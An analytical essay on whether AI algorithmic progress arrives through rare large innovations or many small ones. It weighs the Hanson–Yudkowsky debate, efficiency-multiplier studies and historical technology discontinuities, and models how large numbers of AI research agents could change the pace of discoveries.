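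The next improvement can keep getting larger even when most value comes from small advances. Under a Pareto tail with α = 2, for example, the expected next improvement grows as draws accumulate, but the largest 1% of draws account for only 10% of the total value.

In another post, Hanson argues that single innovations matter less to a nation than to a firm, because a nation combines the work of many teams. He thinks an AI system that could do nearly all human mental work would resemble a nation in this respect. If such a system's ability were the average of 100 equally developed skills, an idea that doubled one skill would raise the average by only 1%. This argument holds only if the skills improve separately, because an idea that doubled all 100 at once would double the average.

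### Yudkowsky and AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky thinks such ideas exist. His example in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. He notes that it reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself, with a simpler design than earlier versions. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. He took this as evidence that a better design can replace a lot of specialised knowledge, and that one laboratory can get far ahead of the rest.

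Hanson replied that one large advance should change our view of AI progress no more than one large earthquake changes our view of earthquakes. The arithmetic supports him if the choice is between two heavy tails. The next record is at least twice as good as the last with probability 1/4 if α = 2 and 1/8 if α = 3, so one such record favours the heavier tail by only 2 to 1. Two in a row favour it by 4 to 1, and Hanson agrees that two would be stronger evidence. But a single draw can be nearly decisive against a thin tail. Among the three tails that each gave a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding 10, a draw above 20 was over 100 million times as likely under the Pareto as under the thin one. AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence than a random draw, though, because people discuss it for the size of the advance.

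Yudkowsky's other argument is about units. In a written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree about whether small technical steps produce small effects. Yudkowsky points out that the original AlphaGo contained little new technology but broke the trend in Go performance. He also uses the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on how many new fissions each fission causes. Over 10,000 generations, the reaction shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its size if that number is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001.

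Alexander illustrates the same point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year, which is a constant step on a logarithmic scale. Hardly anyone notices when it goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely when it goes from 66 to 200.

Christiano answers that sudden jumps mostly happen in quantities nobody is trying to improve. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change could make their descendants vastly better at it. Companies will be trying to make AI useful, so they should find such changes early. His prediction of smooth progress therefore applies mainly to abilities that people are trying to improve. Many researchers working on coding scores could make progress in coding smooth and still be surprised by a jump in some ability that they weren't measuring.

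### How large AI innovations have been

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) changed one component of a small language model's training at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the model represents word order. They measured each change's efficiency multiplier, the factor by which it reduced the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most changes had a multiplier below 2.

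The multipliers also overlapped. The product of the individual estimates is a 21.7-fold gain, but applying the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. On a log scale, the joint gain was about two-thirds of the sum of the individual gains. Each discovery therefore made some of the others less valuable, which a model that draws separate discoveries from a pool does not allow for.

An earlier study estimated that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To explain this gain, Gundlach and colleagues compared small models with larger ones and extrapolated the results to the compute typical of notable models in 2023. They arrived at a total efficiency multiplier of 3,360.

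| Change | Multiplier at 2023 compute | Share of the total log gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and training data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 | 12% |

An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, while a Transformer, introduced in 2017, can process many words at once. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two largest changes make up 88% of the logarithm of their extrapolated total, 3,360. That percentage doesn't account for the 6.5-fold gap between their total and the earlier estimate. Their sample of changes stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

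The breakdown fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's, since one change accounts for most of the gain. But it depends on extrapolating from models with at most 29 million parameters. The fits begin at 10^16 operations, and the extrapolation goes to more than a million times that. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the crucial difference in scaling by 25% either way, the two changes still accounted for most of the log gain. They also warn that few people have studied how to scale large LSTMs, so better settings might reduce the gap.

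### When a gain depends on scale

Neither of the two large changes improved efficiency by a fixed factor. In the experiments, Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute typical in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

To see why, suppose the loss above some minimum falls like C^(−a) with the old method and C^(−b) with the new one, where C is compute and b is larger than a. The new method's multiplier then grows like

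C^(b/a − 1).

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year when compute grows 4.1-fold a year. That implies the advantage is proportional to compute raised to the power of about 0.35, so ten times as much compute roughly doubles the advantage, and a thousand times as much raises it about 11-fold.

The basic model assumes that a draw has one size, but here its size depends on compute. Suppose change A always has a multiplier of 2, while change B has a multiplier of 1 in a small test that grows as compute to the power of 0.35. A thousand teams with small computers would keep A and discard B, even though B would be more than five times as good as A at a thousand times the compute. The best draw in the small test is therefore not the best at full scale, however many teams take part.

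Scale can also change the tail. Suppose every change has a multiplier of 1 in the small test, and its multiplier grows as a power of compute, with exponents drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.02. At a thousand times the compute, the multipliers have a Pareto tail with α of about 7. At a million times the compute, α is about 3.6. The expected next improvement would therefore grow with compute budgets, even if the number of researchers stayed the same. These values are invented, but they show why the α of about 9 from the nanoGPT speedrun may not apply to large models.

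Even the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline model. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, gain a larger advantage over LSTMs as compute rises, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about a factor of 2, which is a measured rate of zero. A forecaster who extends the LSTM trend would predict gains that a company already using Transformers cannot get.

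### Records in games and benchmarks

In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) studied how the size of improvements changes as records accumulate. Their main data were 1,731 records in 25 categories of video game speedrunning, where players try to finish a game as quickly as possible. They then applied a similar model to 1,552 improvements on 435 machine learning benchmarks, using results up to November 2021.

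The typical improvement shrank as a power of the number of earlier records, with an average exponent of −1.30 for speedrunning and −0.57 for machine learning. The tenth improvement was typically about a twentieth the size of the first in speedrunning and about a quarter in machine learning. Erdil and Sevilla measured machine learning improvements by the log-odds of an error, so a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1% counts as a larger improvement than a fall from 50% to 49%.

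Speedrunning improvements shrink like k^(−1.30), fast enough to add up to a finite total, so the records behave as if they are approaching a limit. A limit must exist because no game can take less than zero seconds. Machine learning improvements shrink like k^(−0.57), which is too slow for a finite total. That exponent is close to −0.5, the value for records from a fixed normal distribution, and would suit a thin tail, in which more draws shrink the next improvement slowly.

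I don't put much weight on the match, because no benchmark had more than 13 improvements and Erdil and Sevilla could not tell a power law from an exponential decline. Better hardware also shifted the distribution during those years. Individual improvements varied widely, and about one in 44 would be more than 8.6 times the typical size for its place in the sequence. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that sudden large improvements are unlikely but possible.

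### Jumps in other technologies

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity had been rising by two units a year and suddenly rose by 200 more than expected, that was a 100-year jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that ten events in 37 technological trends clearly produced jumps of more than 100 years, though the investigation's main page gives the number of trends as 38.

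The ten events include the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons. The power of explosives per unit of weight had risen about fourfold in a thousand years, and nuclear weapons then raised it more than 2,000-fold. On average, large and clear jumps made up 14% of the progress in a trend, or 16% when progress is measured in logarithms. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these shares are probably too high for technology in general. Neither the error rate in image recognition after AlexNet in 2012 nor chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 contained a jump worth more than ten years of progress.

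Some of the jumps came from the choice of measure. Aeroplanes gained speed and range gradually, but they could not set a transatlantic speed record until they could fly the whole way. When they did in 1919, the record rose about fourfold. The first transatlantic telegraph was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship could deliver anything longer than about 1,400 words sooner. Grace also found that the steamship *Great Eastern* was a jump of about 400 years if one expected ships to grow exponentially or linearly, but only 11 or 13 years if one extended the accelerating trend in warship sizes.

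These examples support Yudkowsky's point about units more than his claim about the tail. They are also weak evidence about crowding, because AI Impacts did not compare the size of jumps with the number of researchers. A very large jump can follow a sudden increase in research, as nuclear weapons did after the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. But that research also opened up a new source of energy, rather than adding draws from the old distribution of chemical explosives.

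### A thousandfold rise in draws

In September 2026, Anthropic reported having about 30,000 AI agents running at once. Suppose 30 researchers each test about 33 changes a year, and 30,000 agents working at the same pace replace them. The number of draws then rises from about a thousand a year to about a million.

The thousandfold rise is an assumption for the calculation, not Anthropic's estimate. At the speed of Karpathy's agent, 30,000 agents could run over ten million small experiments a day if they had enough chips. But many agents may work together on a single experiment, which would count as one draw.

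The table shows the expected next improvement after 1,000 draws and after 1,000,000. The normal, exponential and Pareto (α = 2) tails have the same parameters as in the earlier tables. The ceiling is at 1, with ν = 4 and c = 1. The pool contains 1,000 multipliers with a Pareto exponent of 1, and larger ones are proportionally easier to find. The pool's row gives the largest multiplier left, with a million independent draws counting as one unit of effort.

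| Assumption | Raw, independent | Raw, correlation 0.5 | Logarithmic, independent | Logarithmic, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin tail (normal) | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.20 → 0.14 | 0.083 → 0.039 | 0.083 → 0.039 |
| Exponential tail | 1 → 1 | 0.53 → 0.52 | 0.13 → 0.068 | 0.11 → 0.062 |
| Pareto tail | 31.6 → 1,000 | 3.0 → 18 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.26 → 0.26 |
| Pool | 394 → 3.8 | 836 → 288 | 6.0 → 1.3 | 6.7 → 5.7 |
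| Ceiling | 0.036 → 0.0063 | 0.041 → 0.016 | 0.042 → 0.0065 | 0.059 → 0.018 |

In the correlated columns, a hidden normal score determines each draw's rank, and half the variance of these scores comes from a component that all draws share. The table sets this component to its average. A pool has no such scores, so its row uses the effective numbers of draws for normal results, about 56 at the start and 2,000 at the end.

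If the agents think alike, the change in each row keeps its direction but can be much smaller. With a Pareto tail, the raw improvement grows about sixfold instead of 32-fold. In the pool, the largest remaining multiplier shrinks about threefold instead of 100-fold, because the agents keep searching in the same places. Christiano's crowd quickly removes the large discoveries only if large discoveries are easier to find than small ones and the crowd's members search differently enough from one another.

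### Smaller steps and faster progress

Progress need not slow when the next improvement is smaller, because improvements may come more often. The table compares expected progress in a year of 1,000 draws with that in a year when agents raise the cumulative total from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The last column covers the following year, when the agents make roughly another million draws from the same distribution.

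| Assumption | 1,000 more draws | First year with agents | Second year with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of improvements | 0.69 | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| Gain, normal tail | 0.19 | 1.62 | 0.14 |
| Gain, exponential tail | 0.69 | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| Gain in logarithms, Pareto tail | 0.35 | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| Gain, ceiling with ν = 4 | 0.026 | 0.13 | 0.005 |

With a normal tail, the expected next improvement falls by 30% during the first year with agents, but there are ten times as many improvements, so total progress is more than eight times as fast. Even with the ceiling, where the expected next improvement falls by more than 80%, the year's progress is about five times as large.

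The burst lasts only a year. In the second year, another million draws double the cumulative total, as a thousand draws did before the agents arrived. Keeping up the faster pace would require another thousandfold increase in draws or a better distribution to draw from.

The faster pace can last if each attempt builds on the best existing method. Suppose one attempt in a thousand improves the current method, by 1% on average. A thousand attempts a year then improve the method by about 1% a year. Now suppose agents make a million attempts in a year at the same success rate, but the average improvement is only 0.1%. The resulting thousand improvements would still make the method about 2.7 times as good if the agents could apply them one after another.

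They probably could not, because many experiments would run at the same time. If each takes a week, there are only 52 rounds a year, with about 19 improvements in each. Suppose the company keeps only the best one from each round, and improvement sizes are exponentially distributed. The average improvement it adopts is then about 0.35%, roughly a third of the old size, but the method improves by about 20% a year instead of 1%.

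Computing power may limit the search for improvements more than the number of agents does. If a thousand times as many experiments share the same chips, each can use only a thousandth as much compute. An improvement whose advantage grows with compute as fast as the Transformer's did over the LSTM would then look about 11 times smaller in each test, and the agents might discard it.
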